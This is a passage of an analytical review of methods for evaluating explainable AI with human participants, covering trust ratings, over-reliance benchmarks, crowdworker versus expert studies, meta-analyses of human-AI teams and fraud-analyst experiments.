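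For each claim, participants chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. Afterwards they rated their agreement with ten statements, for example that the system was competent, that it was honest and that they would feel comfortable acting on its information.

People who gave higher trust ratings followed the AI more often, with a correlation of 0.425, so the ratings account for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed it. If both measures roughly followed a bell curve, the person with the higher trust rating would also have followed the AI more often in about 64% of randomly chosen pairs of participants, compared with 50% by chance. Trust ratings were more weakly correlated with how often people said they had used the explanation (0.26) and the evidence (−0.29).

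Even the 0.425 needs careful interpretation. Participants gave the ratings last, so some may have rated the AI highly because they had just decided to use it several times. Following the AI also doesn't by itself show good judgment, since half of its verdicts were wrong.

The correlations are also inconsistent. Warren and colleagues report that trust correlated negatively with following the AI within each of the three groups (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). The groups hardly differed in their average trust ratings (32.0 to 33.9 on a scale from 10 to 50) or in how often they followed the AI (52% to 58%), so combining them can't turn negative correlations into a clearly positive one. The three figures average −0.29, which is also the correlation between trust and use of the evidence, so they may belong to that analysis. Until someone clears this up, the figure of 0.425 is provisional.

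*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis by Sun (2026), who co-authored the study, reports the same numbers but calls the trust ratings "subjective reliance". The new name makes the correlation look like a comparison between what people said about their reliance and what they did. But only four of the ten statements are about depending on the system. The others are about its competence, its honesty and the intentions behind it.

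Explanations improved people's opinions of the help they got, but made no statistically significant difference to how often they followed the AI, whether it was right or wrong. On a five-point scale, the two groups with explanations rated the helpfulness of the AI at 3.80 and 3.88, against 3.32 for the group with only the restatement. People followed 32% of the AI's wrong verdicts with explanations of certainty, 39% with explanations of the verdict and 36% with neither.

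The explanations led people to check less. In the group without them, 83% of participants opened both passages of evidence for every claim, compared with 55% and 57% in the other groups. This difference does not show up in the trust ratings or the reliance rates. The reduced checking did no detectable harm in this study, but the passages were short and only one click away. If a tool made analysts on a safety team stop looking sooner, it could matter a great deal.

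People's reports of their own behaviour also need checking. Participants who had received no real explanation still said they had based 34% of their decisions on the AI's explanation. They may have meant the restated verdict, but a researcher who relied on these reports would have wrongly concluded that they had used a real explanation.

### Satisfaction and learning in a chess experiment

Ratings can also miss a real difference in what explanations teach. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), Mechanical Turk workers solved chess puzzles involving two tactics, one of which was the fork, where a piece attacks two others at once. During practice, a program recommended a better move whenever someone went wrong. One group received only the recommendation. A placebo group also received an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous". Another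 group received an explanation they could learn from, such as this one for the same puzzle: "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." Everyone then solved test puzzles without help.

On the test, people who had received informative explanations scored 0.129 on average, about a quarter higher than the placebo group's 0.102. The group without explanations scored 0.110, which wasn't significantly different from the informative group's score. Yet the three groups didn't differ significantly in their satisfaction with the practice or the program, or in how much explanatory power they thought the program had. A questionnaire alone would have given the researchers no reason to prefer the informative explanations.

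Shymanski and colleagues conclude that people were equally satisfied with both kinds of explanation, but the data are too limited to show this. With 32 and 35 people answering the questionnaire in those two groups, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, and could easily have missed a smaller one. The researchers had also expected empty explanations to satisfy people more than none at all, but they didn't find this.

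The test result is fragile too. After removing unfinished, very slow and error-filled attempts, the researchers had 208 attempts by 70 people. Attempts by the same person are not independent, so an analysis that treats them as independent will overstate the strength of the evidence. The experiment gives one example of ratings missing something, but it can't show how often this happens.

### What ratings are good for

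A questionnaire is still the most direct way to measure an attitude, and sometimes the attitude matters. Analysts who can choose their tools may abandon one they find irritating or suspect is wrong, however well it performs in a test that requires them to use it. Trust ratings can help researchers spot this risk and, if repeated during a study, can show whether trust falls after a visible error and whether it recovers.

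Participants' opinions can also help explain a disappointing result. Some participants in the fact-checking study called the explanations of certainty contradictory and confused, which suggests a problem with the wording that reliance rates alone wouldn't have revealed. In the chess experiment, the rest of the screen blurred briefly whenever the program gave an explanation. Shymanski and colleagues suspect this annoyed people. Asking participants whether it did would have let them test the idea.

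For any of these purposes, a trust questionnaire has to actually measure trust. Of the 32 papers in Vereschak and colleagues' review that used a questionnaire with several questions, 19 had modified an existing one, and none had checked that the new version still worked. Another 24 used a single question, which is quick to answer but a crude measure because trust has several parts. Warren and colleagues used an established scale by McKnight that covers both positive expectations and vulnerability. That makes it a better choice than most, though even a good questionnaire can't make participants feel at risk if the study doesn't put them at risk.

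### When following a wrong AI is a mistake

Researchers often treat over-reliance as a flaw in people's judgement. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that this is justified only if participants had enough information to know what a good decision was. In their example, someone sees a weather forecast and takes an umbrella. Even if it stays dry, taking the umbrella may have been the right decision given the forecast.

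Their standard is a rational agent who has exactly the information that participants had. Before deciding, the agent sees a signal *v*, which in an XAI study includes the case, the AI's advice and any explanation. The truth *θ* is unknown. If π(*v*, *θ*) is the probability that this signal and this truth occur together, the agent's belief after seeing the signal is

*q*(*θ*) = π(*v*, *θ*) ÷ Σ π(*v*, *θ′*),

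where the sum runs over every possible truth *θ′*. The agent then picks the action *a* with the highest expected score, Σ *q*(*θ*)*S*(*a*, *θ*), where *S* is the rule for scoring decisions. Participants can only approach this standard if they know which answers are possible, how the researchers will score them, and how signals relate to the truth.

Telling participants the AI's accuracy may not be enough. In one of the invented studies that Hullman and colleagues analyse, people use a model that predicts delays to decide whether to book flights. They learn that the model is right 80% of the time, but not how often flights are late. Suppose it is right for 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones. If half of all flights are late, a predicted delay will happen 80% of the time. But if only 10 in 100 are late, the model will flag 8 of those and also 18 of the 90 punctual ones, so a predicted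 delay will happen in only 8 of 26 cases, or 31%. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a traveller should believe a predicted delay only in the first situation, but participants can't know which situation they are in.

Hullman and colleagues applied their standard to 46 published studies of decisions made with AI. It was relevant to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only seven of the 39 gave participants enough information in every condition, and three did so in some conditions. Twenty-five gave too little, and four didn't report enough detail to tell.

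By this standard, the two experiments on fact-checking and chess also have problems. In the fact-checking instructions, the researchers told participants that high certainty meant the verdict was very likely to be correct. But they had chosen the claims so that the AI was right on two of its four high-certainty verdicts and two of its four low-certainty ones. Participants followed the AI more when its certainty was high (63% against 47%), as the instructions gave them reason to do, but this did not help them. There was also no penalty for choosing to do more research, so a participant could have picked that option every time without making a clear mistake.

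In the chess experiment, participants were paid mainly for accuracy, but their scores depended equally on speed. Each mistake on a test puzzle reduced the bonus for that puzzle by 20%, while speed mattered only because unfinished puzzles earned nothing. The researchers calculated each score as 1 ÷ √(moves × seconds). Someone who solved a puzzle in the minimum two moves and 50 seconds would score 0.1. Someone who needed four moves but took 25 seconds would get the same score and a smaller bonus. A careful player who aimed for the bonus could therefore score lower than a hasty one.

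### The food task against the rational benchmark

In the fat-content decision task, people who saw the AI's recommendations with explanations were right about 74% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of explanation, compared with 46% for people working alone. They would have done slightly better, at 75%, by accepting every recommendation. But that would have meant accepting all of the AI's errors too, which is total over-reliance by the usual measure.

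On a yes-or-no question where both kinds of mistake count equally, it makes sense to overrule the AI only when it is more likely to be wrong than right. The AI in this task was right three times as often as it was wrong, so overruling it raises a person's score only if they reject its wrong answers at more than three times the rate they reject its right ones. With examples, participants overruled 63% of its wrong answers and 22% of its right ones, a ratio of 2.9. With ingredients, they overruled 48% and 19%, a ratio of 2.5. Both ratios are just under three, so participants scored slightly lower than if they had accepted every answer.

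A sensible policy therefore led to some over-reliance. General advice to be more sceptical wouldn't have helped these participants unless it also made them better at telling the AI's errors from its correct answers. A sufficiently attentive person could still have beaten the 75% from blind acceptance, because some explanations contained visible mistakes.

This calculation uses figures from the finished experiment. Participants could have chosen the policy knowingly only if the instructions or earlier plates had shown them that the AI was right more often than they were. If they didn't know this, it would be wrong either to call their decisions irrational or to praise them for sensibly following the AI. The comparison between explanations stands either way. Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomised experiment can show which condition led to more correct answers even if participants lacked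 information. It can't show that people in the worse condition reasoned badly.

### Errors that a team has to catch anyway

A safety team may find all this irrelevant. If an AI tool wrongly reports that a model is safe and an analyst accepts the report, the flaw goes undetected whether or not accepting it was reasonable. The share of errors that people catch therefore matters to the team in itself, even if a benchmark doesn't count reasonable misses as mistakes.

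The objection is right about what the team needs to know, but much of it concerns the scoring rule, which can be changed. Counting correct answers treats a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad. Suppose instead that accepting a wrong answer costs *c* times as much as rejecting a right one. If *e* is the AI's error rate, *h* the share of its errors that people overrule and *f* the share of its correct answers that they overrule, then their overruling is worthwhile when

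*c* × *e* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

For the participants who saw examples, *e* was 0.25, *h* was 0.63 and *f* was 0.22. They would have done better than by blindly accepting the AI's answers if a missed error had been just 5% worse than a false alarm. If the AI had been wrong on only one plate in 20 and people had behaved the same way, a missed error would have had to be about 6.6 times as bad as a false alarm. A team that considers a missed flaw a hundred times worse than an afternoon wasted on a false alarm has good reason to investigate even when it thinks the AI is probably right.

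But the participants weren't working under the team's priorities. People who believe every mistake counts equally have little reason to follow up faint suspicions, so they may catch a smaller share of errors than a team with different instructions would. Their rate is still relevant to the team, but it shouldn't be read as a limit on what people can do.

It also helps to know why people missed an error, because the remedies differ. An over-reliance rate combines four causes that Hullman and colleagues separate. A participant may start with the wrong idea of how often the AI errs, in which case a team could give its analysts better information. They may fail to notice a mistake in the explanation, which calls for a clearer display. They may notice it but give it too little weight, or weigh it correctly and still choose the wrong action for the stated goal. Training might help with both of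 these last two problems.

Meeting the benchmark can make a study less like safety work, though. Researchers can tell participants that a quarter of the AI's answers are wrong, but nobody can tell a safety team how many models contain a hidden flaw. Hullman and colleagues argue that leaving the figure out doesn't give participants the beliefs that people have in real life, even though it seems more realistic. Each participant guesses what the researchers have in mind, so the results mix differences in guessing with differences in judgement.

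One way to ease the conflict is to ask participants both what they would do and how likely they think the AI is to be wrong. Hullman and colleagues recommend paying for such estimates with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people expect to earn most by reporting what they really believe. Readers can then weigh the two kinds of mistake as their own workplace would. A participant who thinks there is a 30% chance that the AI is wrong should accept its answer if missing an error is as bad as rejecting a correct answer. If missing an error is ten times as bad, the same estimate is a reason to reject the answer, because 10 × 0.3 is more than 0.7.

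## Checking the participants: crowdworkers, domain experts and pooled results

A study with a suitable task and a sound outcome measure can still mislead a safety team if the participants use explanations differently than the team would. Most researchers recruit lay people, and hardly any have tested for such differences by giving lay people and professionals the same task.

### Who takes part

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps. At least 42 of them (61.8%) used lay people, mostly from Mechanical Turk. Another 11 gave no information about their participants. Müller presumes these were lay people too, which would bring the share to 78%. Six studies (8.8%) used domain experts, four (5.9%) used AI experts, and the remaining five used people with a technical background, such as computer science students. The AI experts are the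 participants most like a safety team, but four studies are too few to show how the effects of saliency maps depend on who is looking at them.

Many explanation methods are never tested in a user study. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found 18,254 papers on XAI in a large database. Only 253 had terms related to human testing in the title or abstract, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had tested explanations with people.

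The true share is probably higher. The search counted a paper only if its title or abstract contained a word such as "human" or "user" closely followed by one such as "evaluation", "test" or "interview". "Study" wasn't on the list, so the search would have missed an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". Müller also noticed that abstracts often don't mention a paper's user study. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at only 7%. But they also cite Nauta and colleagues' survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, one in five of which included a test of the method with users.

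Their remarks on how researchers describe participants are more useful than the headline figure to someone assessing a single study. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part. Many gave no information about the participants' expertise or their relationship to the researchers, which matters because colleagues of a method's inventors may be inclined to judge it favourably. Several included only two or three domain experts.

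### What participants know and why they take part

Labels such as "lay person" and "expert" combine several differences between participants. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, ask researchers to report separately what participants know about the subject matter, about data analysis and about AI. Participants also differ in motivation. A crowdworker who earns a fixed amount per task has a reason to finish quickly, while a safety researcher has to defend her conclusions to colleagues.

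These differences don't always go together. Crowdworkers know enough to label photographs of cats and dogs, but those who judged the fat content of meals did no better than chance on their own. A radiologist knows a lot about X-rays but may know nothing about how a saliency map works. A safety team studies the AI model itself, so its members' subject knowledge and AI knowledge largely overlap.

An experiment with doctors is therefore not necessarily a better guide to a safety team than one with crowdworkers. Doctors are more like the team in that they make difficult professional judgements, but they may misread an explanation in ways that someone who knows the method would not. However, Suh and colleagues cite evidence that even domain experts who helped to design explanation methods can be vastly overconfident about how well they understand them.

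It is hard to predict whether domain knowledge makes an explanation more or less useful. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, expected experts to benefit more because they can check an explanation against what they know. But Ziadeh and Knoche report that people who know the subject well can often decide from the raw data, so they rely less on explanations of single outputs and care more about how the model works overall.

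Both may be right, because an explanation may help most when a person knows enough to check it but not enough to have spotted the problem without it. This fits an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, which Senoner and colleagues discuss, where non-specialist physicians reviewing X-rays benefited from correct advice with explanations. However, the explanations were annotations by human experts, so the experiment can't show what an AI's real explanations would have done. If the benefit does rise and then fall with knowledge, explanations could help either novices or experts more, depending on how difficult the cases are.

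### The same task with factory workers and crowdworkers

Senoner and colleagues ran one of the few direct comparisons of domain experts and crowdworkers. In a Siemens factory in Switzerland, workers had 35 minutes to inspect photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective. Each photograph appeared next to a picture of a faultless board. An AI gave every board a quality score from 0 to 100, and the researchers told workers that a score below 90 suggested a defect. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap marking where the AI suspected the defect. The researchers gave the same task to Mechanical Turk workers. In a separate experiment, radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, again with a score and either with or without a heatmap.

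In each cell of the table, the first figure is for people who saw only the score and the second is for people who also saw the heatmap. Balanced accuracy is the average of a person's accuracy on faultless cases and on defective ones, so someone who approves everything scores 50%.

| | Factory workers, circuit boards | Crowdworkers, circuit boards | Radiologists, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in the analysis | 48 | 288 | 113 |
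| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% → 96.3% | 81.4% → 87.6% | 79.1% → 83.8% |
| Share of defects or lesions found | 82.0% → 93.0% | 66.4% → 77.7% | 90.4% → 90.4% |
| AI's correct verdicts followed | 93.5% → 98.6% | 92.9% → 95.2% | 72.4% → 82.1% |
| AI's wrong verdicts overruled | 86.4% → 96.9% | 65.8% → 79.1% | 57.7% → 50.8% |

The heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points among factory workers and by 6.3 among crowdworkers. On this task, an experiment with crowdworkers alone would have shown the right direction and roughly the right size of the effect. But it would have underestimated how accurate factory workers are, since crowdworkers with the heatmap were slightly less accurate than factory workers without it.

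Senoner and colleagues describe the crowdworkers' gain as slightly smaller than the factory workers', but the estimates are too imprecise to show that it was smaller at all. Their standard errors are 2.178 and 1.733, so the standard error of their difference is √(2.178² + 1.733²) ≈ 2.8 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +7, so factory workers may have gained anywhere from 4 points less than crowdworkers to 7 points more.

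The factory workers and radiologists were both experts, but in most respects the factory workers' gains look more like the crowdworkers' than the radiologists'. The heatmap didn't help radiologists find more lesions, and those who had it overruled fewer of the AI's errors. They improved because they followed more of the AI's correct verdicts and raised fewer false alarms. The AI was also much less accurate on X-rays than on circuit boards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the task. Still, anyone who expected the radiologists to handle AI errors as the factory workers did, because both groups were experts, would have been wrong.

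The close match between factory workers and crowdworkers may not extend to harder tasks. Senoner and colleagues compared the two groups on circuit boards because a lay person can check each board against a picture of a faultless one. They considered this hardly possible with X-rays, because healthy chests look very different from one another. The comparison therefore used the task better suited to crowdworkers. Safety teams have no picture of a faultless model to check against, so the match may not extend to their work either.

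The figures on overruling the AI also depend on very few cases. The AI's published accuracy implies that it misjudged only five of the 200 boards, with two missed defects and three false alarms, and both groups saw the same five errors. If the heatmaps made all five easy to spot, by highlighting either the right place or nothing in particular, the two groups might differ much more on other errors.

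### Who is left after the exclusions

The crowdworkers in the table are a selected group. Of the 861 who started, 117 dropped out, 152 failed the tutorial and 92 ran out of time. Senoner and colleagues excluded another 70 for obvious misbehaviour, such as approving every board. That left 430, almost exactly half, of whom 142 did the task without AI. In the factory, all 56 workers passed the tutorial and 48 remained in the analysis. The crowdworkers' results therefore apply to people who can learn the task and keep up with it, who probably resemble factory workers more than the average crowdworker does.

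Exclusions can also distort the measured effect. Workers took the tutorial before they were randomly assigned to a group, so the heatmap couldn't have affected who failed it. It could have affected who ran out of time, though, and in the factory five of the six workers who did were in the group without heatmaps. When the researchers put everyone back in, the heatmap's effect changed little, from 7.7 points to 8.1.

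The groups were also paid differently. Factory workers received their normal salary, and radiologists received a fee that didn't depend on performance. Crowdworkers received $5 and could earn up to $3 more for labelling defects correctly. They knew the least about circuit boards but were the only group with a direct financial reason to find the defects. The bonus may have made up for some of their lack of knowledge, so we can't infer from the experiment how crowdworkers on a flat fee would compare with professionals.

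Senoner and colleagues collected the crowdworkers' data in July 2021, before chatbots were in wide use. They admitted only workers with an approval rating above 95% and used a tutorial, a time limit and checks for suspicious answers. These precautions catch careless or slow workers but may miss someone who passes the questions to a language model, because its answers can be quick and good.

How much this would distort a study depends on how participants use the model. Suppose 30% of participants copy a model's answers without giving it the explanation. An explanation that improves everyone else's accuracy by 10 points will then appear to improve accuracy by only 7. If participants do give the model the explanation, the study partly measures how well that model uses explanations, which the experiments with simulated participants do deliberately.

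Secret AI use distorts results differently when a study compares people who have an AI with people who are supposed to work alone. Suppose people score 60% alone and 75% with the AI. If 30% of those who are supposed to work alone secretly use an equally helpful AI, their group's average rises to 64.5%, and the measured benefit falls from 15 points to 10.5. A recent online study is more convincing if the researchers also ran the task with a smaller, supervised group and got similar results.

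### Two meta-analyses with different answers

Direct comparisons are rare, so one alternative is to pool many studies and check whether those with crowdworkers report different results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) did this with 106 experiments on people working with AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers and extract the data.

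Both analyses express effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two conditions in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.64 means that the average person with AI does better than about 74% of people working alone.

| | 2024 analysis | *AutoAnalysis*, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Mostly non-generative | Generative only |
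| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Effects | 370 | 1,955 |
| Gain over people alone (95% confidence interval) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Difference from the better of person or AI alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Crowdworkers compared with others | No significant difference | Smaller gains (*p* < 0.001) |
| AI with explanations compared with AI without | No significant difference | Larger gains (*p* = 0.002) |

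In both analyses, people did better overall with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. The results differ on crowdworkers and on explanations, the two findings most relevant to the external validity of XAI studies.

The 2024 and later analyses disagree less than they seem to, because a non-significant difference isn't evidence of no difference. In the 2024 analysis, the gain over people alone was 0.62 for crowdworkers and 0.66 for other participants, and 0.62 with explanations and 0.65 without. If we treat the groups as independent, the confidence intervals are compatible with a true difference of about 0.2 in either comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues' data therefore didn't justify their 2024 claim that these factors have no impact on how effective the collaboration is. The later analysis included five times as many effects,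 so it could detect differences that the earlier one would have missed.

The two sets of studies also differ in the kind of help the AI gave. Generative AI can write a whole report or lesson, and its explanation may be a paragraph of argument that contains much of the answer, which is very different from a saliency map on an X-ray. The earlier analysis also required every study to report how well the AI did alone. The later one required this only for its second comparison, so it included many studies that hadn't tested the AI by itself.

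Another possible reason is that some crowdworkers may secretly use AI when they are supposed to be working alone, which would shrink the measured gain. This should affect studies from the last few years more than those from 2020, but it is only a guess, since neither analysis tests it.

### Why the comparisons are exploratory

Vaccaro and colleagues call their 2026 results on participants and explanations exploratory. They analyzed many study characteristics separately and didn't correct for the number of comparisons, though *p*-values this small would remain significant after a correction for 20 comparisons. The larger problem is that nobody randomly assigned studies to use crowdworkers or explanations, so studies that differ in one respect tend to differ in others.

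If crowdworker studies use different tasks from other studies, pooled results can show a difference between participants that is really due to the tasks. Suppose AI help produces an average gain of 0.4 on short labelling tasks and 0.7 on long writing tasks, whoever does them. If 80% of crowdworker studies use labelling tasks and the rest use writing tasks, their average gain will be 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.46. If only 30% of the other studies use labelling tasks, their average will be 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.61. Crowdworkers then appear to benefit less from AI, even though the type of participant makes no difference.

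Mistakes in classifying the studies could add to the problem. In the automated analysis, a second AI agent checked samples of 30 papers and agreed with 90% of the decisions made from abstracts and 83% from full texts. It found no errors in the means, standard deviations and sample sizes. Vaccaro and colleagues say larger independent audits are still needed, including of how the agents coded the studies' characteristics. The 2024 analysis also probably reverses its counts of effects from experts and non-experts. Its supplement lists 235 effects from experts and 135 from non-experts, but it also lists 164 from crowdworkers, few of whom can have been experts.

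The labels "crowdworker" and "domain expert" may also miss how good participants are at the task compared with the AI. The 2024 analysis includes a study by Cabrera and colleagues, who drew participants from the same pool for several tasks and used an AI that was equally accurate on each. People working alone were worse than the AI at spotting fake hotel reviews (55% against 73%) and reached 69% with its help. In identifying birds, where they were better than the AI (81% against 73%), its help raised their accuracy to 90%.

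The same pattern held across the 2024 data. Combining people and AI beat either alone by 0.46 on average when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. A safety team could therefore learn more from how participants' solo performance compared with the AI's than from whether the researchers called them experts.

### A gain over people alone is not the explanation's effect

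The finding that people gained more from AI with explanations doesn't show that the explanations caused the difference. Both meta-analyses measure the gain over people working alone, which has two parts:

gain over people alone = effect of the AI's output + further effect of the explanation.

In Senoner and colleagues' study, crowdworkers' balanced accuracy was 72.4% without AI, 81.4% with the AI's score and 87.6% with the score and the heatmap. The heatmap contributed about 6 of the roughly 15 points gained. Without the score-only group, the whole gain would have looked like the heatmap's effect. In a meta-analysis, studies with explanations can show larger gains simply because they used a better AI.

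To isolate the explanation's effect, researchers have to compare people who have the AI and an explanation with people who have the AI alone. Müller mentions an earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which found that people with the AI and explanations did better than people without AI, but no better than people with the AI alone.

Müller's own review also found mixed results. It included 47 studies that compared saliency maps with no explanation. Of these, 55% reported a benefit, 30% a negative effect and 70% no effect, with many studies counted more than once because their results varied by condition. These counts of studies show that the effect varies, but not how large it is on average.

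### From an average to a new setting

Even a well-estimated average may be a poor guide to the effect in a particular workplace. *I*² is the share of the variation between measured effects that comes from real differences rather than sampling error. For the gain over people alone, it was 93.8% in the 2024 analysis and 92.9% in the 2026 one. But *I*² doesn't measure how widely the effects vary. In very large studies, sampling error is so small that even slight real differences would produce a high *I*².

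The spread of the true effects has its own measure, the between-study variance τ². It accounts for the difference between two kinds of interval. A confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average effect, *ĝ*:

*ĝ* ± *t* × SE.

A prediction interval gives the range in which the true effect in a new setting is likely to fall:

*ĝ* ± *t* × √(τ² + SE²).

SE is the standard error of the average, and *t* is about 1.98 for a 95% interval with this many experiments. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues reported an average gain of 0.64 over people alone and a τ² of 0.40. The standard error was about 0.054, so the 95% prediction interval is

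0.64 ± 1.98 × √(0.40 + 0.054²) = −0.62 to 1.90.

The confidence interval for the average effect, 0.53 to 0.74, lies entirely above zero, but the prediction interval for a new setting runs from a substantial loss to a very large gain. If the true effects follow a bell curve, AI help would make people perform worse in about one new setting in six. More studies would narrow the confidence interval but not remove the variation between settings, so even if we knew the average exactly, the prediction interval would still run from about −0.6 to 1.9.

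For the comparison with the better of person or AI alone, the average is −0.23 and τ² is 1.19, so the same calculation gives a prediction interval from −2.4 to 1.9. This implies that the combination would beat both in about 42% of new settings, despite the negative average. The raw data are consistent with this, as 140 of the 315 effects from decision tasks scored on accuracy (44%) were positive. *I*² alone isn't enough to calculate a prediction interval, so the figures in *AutoAnalysis* can't show whether effects vary as widely with generative AI.

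A prediction interval also assumes that the new setting resembles a random pick from those already studied. Those settings mostly involve short decision tasks, while a safety team may spend weeks searching a model for an unknown flaw, so the team's real uncertainty is greater than the interval suggests. The interval describes the benefit of having an AI's help compared with having none. To predict the benefit of adding an explanation, the team would need the average and variance of that effect across studies, which neither meta-analysis estimates.

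## Checking the working conditions: two experiments with fraud analysts

Researchers can recruit the right professionals, give them their usual task and still get misleading results if the working conditions differ from those on the job. In two experiments, the same three fraud analysts reviewed purchases from the same online merchant, with the same kinds of explanation. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reported that explanations recovered some of the accuracy the analysts lost when they saw an AI's fraud score. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) then brought the conditions closer to the analysts' normal work in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. This time, explanations slowed the analysts down and didn't measurably improve their decisions.

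### The job and the 2021 experiment

The merchant's AI scores every purchase from 0 to 1000 for its risk of fraud. The system automatically approves purchases below 500 and declines those above 617. Analysts review those in between and a few flagged by other rules, so they work mostly on cases where the score is least conclusive.

For each purchase, an analyst can look at over a hundred pieces of information, such as the addresses, items, buyer's device and card history. The explanations listed the six that had influenced the score most, in red if they pointed towards fraud and in green if they pointed away from it. Both experiments used three methods to choose the six: LIME, TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees) and TreeInterpreter, which adds up how each branching in those trees moved the score.

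Jesus and colleagues gave the analysts 200 past purchases with no help from the AI, 200 with its score, and 300 with the score and each kind of explanation. They selected the purchases so that half were fraudulent, which means that approving everything would have been right 50% of the time. The analysts were right 62.0% of the time on their own, 51.0% with the score, and between 56.5% and 59.7% with explanations. With only the score, the analysts did hardly better than if they had approved every purchase.

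The recovery is uncertain because the gain of 5.5 to 8.7 points from explanations was not statistically significant, even by the researchers' lenient threshold of 10%. The drop from 62.0% to 51.0% was significant only by that threshold (*p* = 0.08). Jesus and colleagues had planned their experiment to detect differences of about 15 points, so it was too small to settle whether a gain half that size was real. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the gain as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues say it was not.

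### Closer to a working day

Amarasinghe and colleagues used new purchases from the same merchant and kept fraud at 15%, its actual rate among reviewed purchases. Analysts could escalate a suspicious purchase to a senior colleague, as they can at work. There, the senior colleague may do more research or phone the customer. For the experiment, the researchers assumed that this colleague always decides correctly but takes 600 seconds. In the 2021 experiment, analysts could not escalate suspicious purchases and had to guess.

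They also measured how much money mistakes would cost and asked the same questions about confidence and information quality in every condition. Two new conditions used placebo explanations. Each of the seven conditions had 500 purchases.

With its larger samples, the new experiment could measure more precisely how often analysts blocked legitimate purchases, but less precisely how often they caught fraud. At a fraud rate of 15%, 500 purchases include only about 75 frauds, compared with 100 in the 2021 score-only condition and 150 in each explanation condition. The same problem arises whenever a study restores a realistic base rate and the thing people are looking for is rare.

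### Counting money instead of mistakes

Accuracy treats a missed $2,000 fraud and a wrongly blocked $20 purchase as equally bad. Amarasinghe and colleagues replaced it with percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue that the merchant loses through wrong decisions:

regret = [(*β* + *δλ*) × *B* + *α* × *M*] ÷ [(1 + *λ*) × *L*].

*B* is the total value of the legitimate sales that the analyst blocked, *M* is the total value of the frauds she missed, and *L* is the total value of all the legitimate sales. The other symbols describe the merchant's business:

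- *λ* = 3 means that a customer's future purchases are worth three times the current one.
- *β* = 0.5 is the chance that blocking a legitimate purchase loses the sale. The customer may pay in another way instead.
- *δ* = 0.1 is the chance that it loses the customer for good.
- *α* = 3 means that a missed fraud costs three times its value, including the refund, the lost goods, the fees and the risk of attracting more fraud.

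Amarasinghe and colleagues print *α* as −3. The negative sign makes sense when calculating revenue, where a missed fraud counts as a loss, but in the formula for regret it would mean that missed frauds reduce regret, so the value there has to be +3. A wrongly blocked sale then costs 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times its value, and a missed fraud costs 3.75 times as much as a wrongly blocked sale of the same value.

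Suppose an analyst reviews 100 sales of $100 each, 15 of them fraudulent. Each legitimate sale is worth $400 to the merchant, including future purchases, so the 85 legitimate sales are worth $34,000. Each missed fraud costs the merchant $300, and each blocked legitimate sale costs $80. If the analyst misses 8 frauds and blocks 8 legitimate sales, she is right 84% of the time, and her mistakes cost $3,040. Her regret is that cost as a share of the $34,000, or 8.9%. A colleague who misses 10 frauds but blocks only 4 legitimate sales is right more often, 86% of the time, but his mistakes cost more, at $3,320, and his regret is 9.8%.

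An analyst who approved all 100 sales would be right 85% of the time, with a regret of 13.2%. No condition in the new experiment reached 85% accuracy, so a manager who looked only at accuracy might conclude that the merchant should stop checking for fraud.

The regret figures depend on estimates of what customers are worth and how they react. Amarasinghe and colleagues based these estimates on data and conversations with the analysts, and report that their findings still held when they varied the values. Another merchant would still need its own estimates.

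### Slower and more confident

The table gives the results for all seven conditions. Everything below the first row includes the AI's score.

| Information shown | Regret | Time per decision | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate sales blocked | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% |
| AI's score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% |
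| Score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% |

The AI's score raised the analysts' accuracy by almost 6 points but made no detectable difference to regret. With the score, they blocked fewer legitimate sales, which is a cheaper mistake than missing a fraud, and caught about the same share of frauds.

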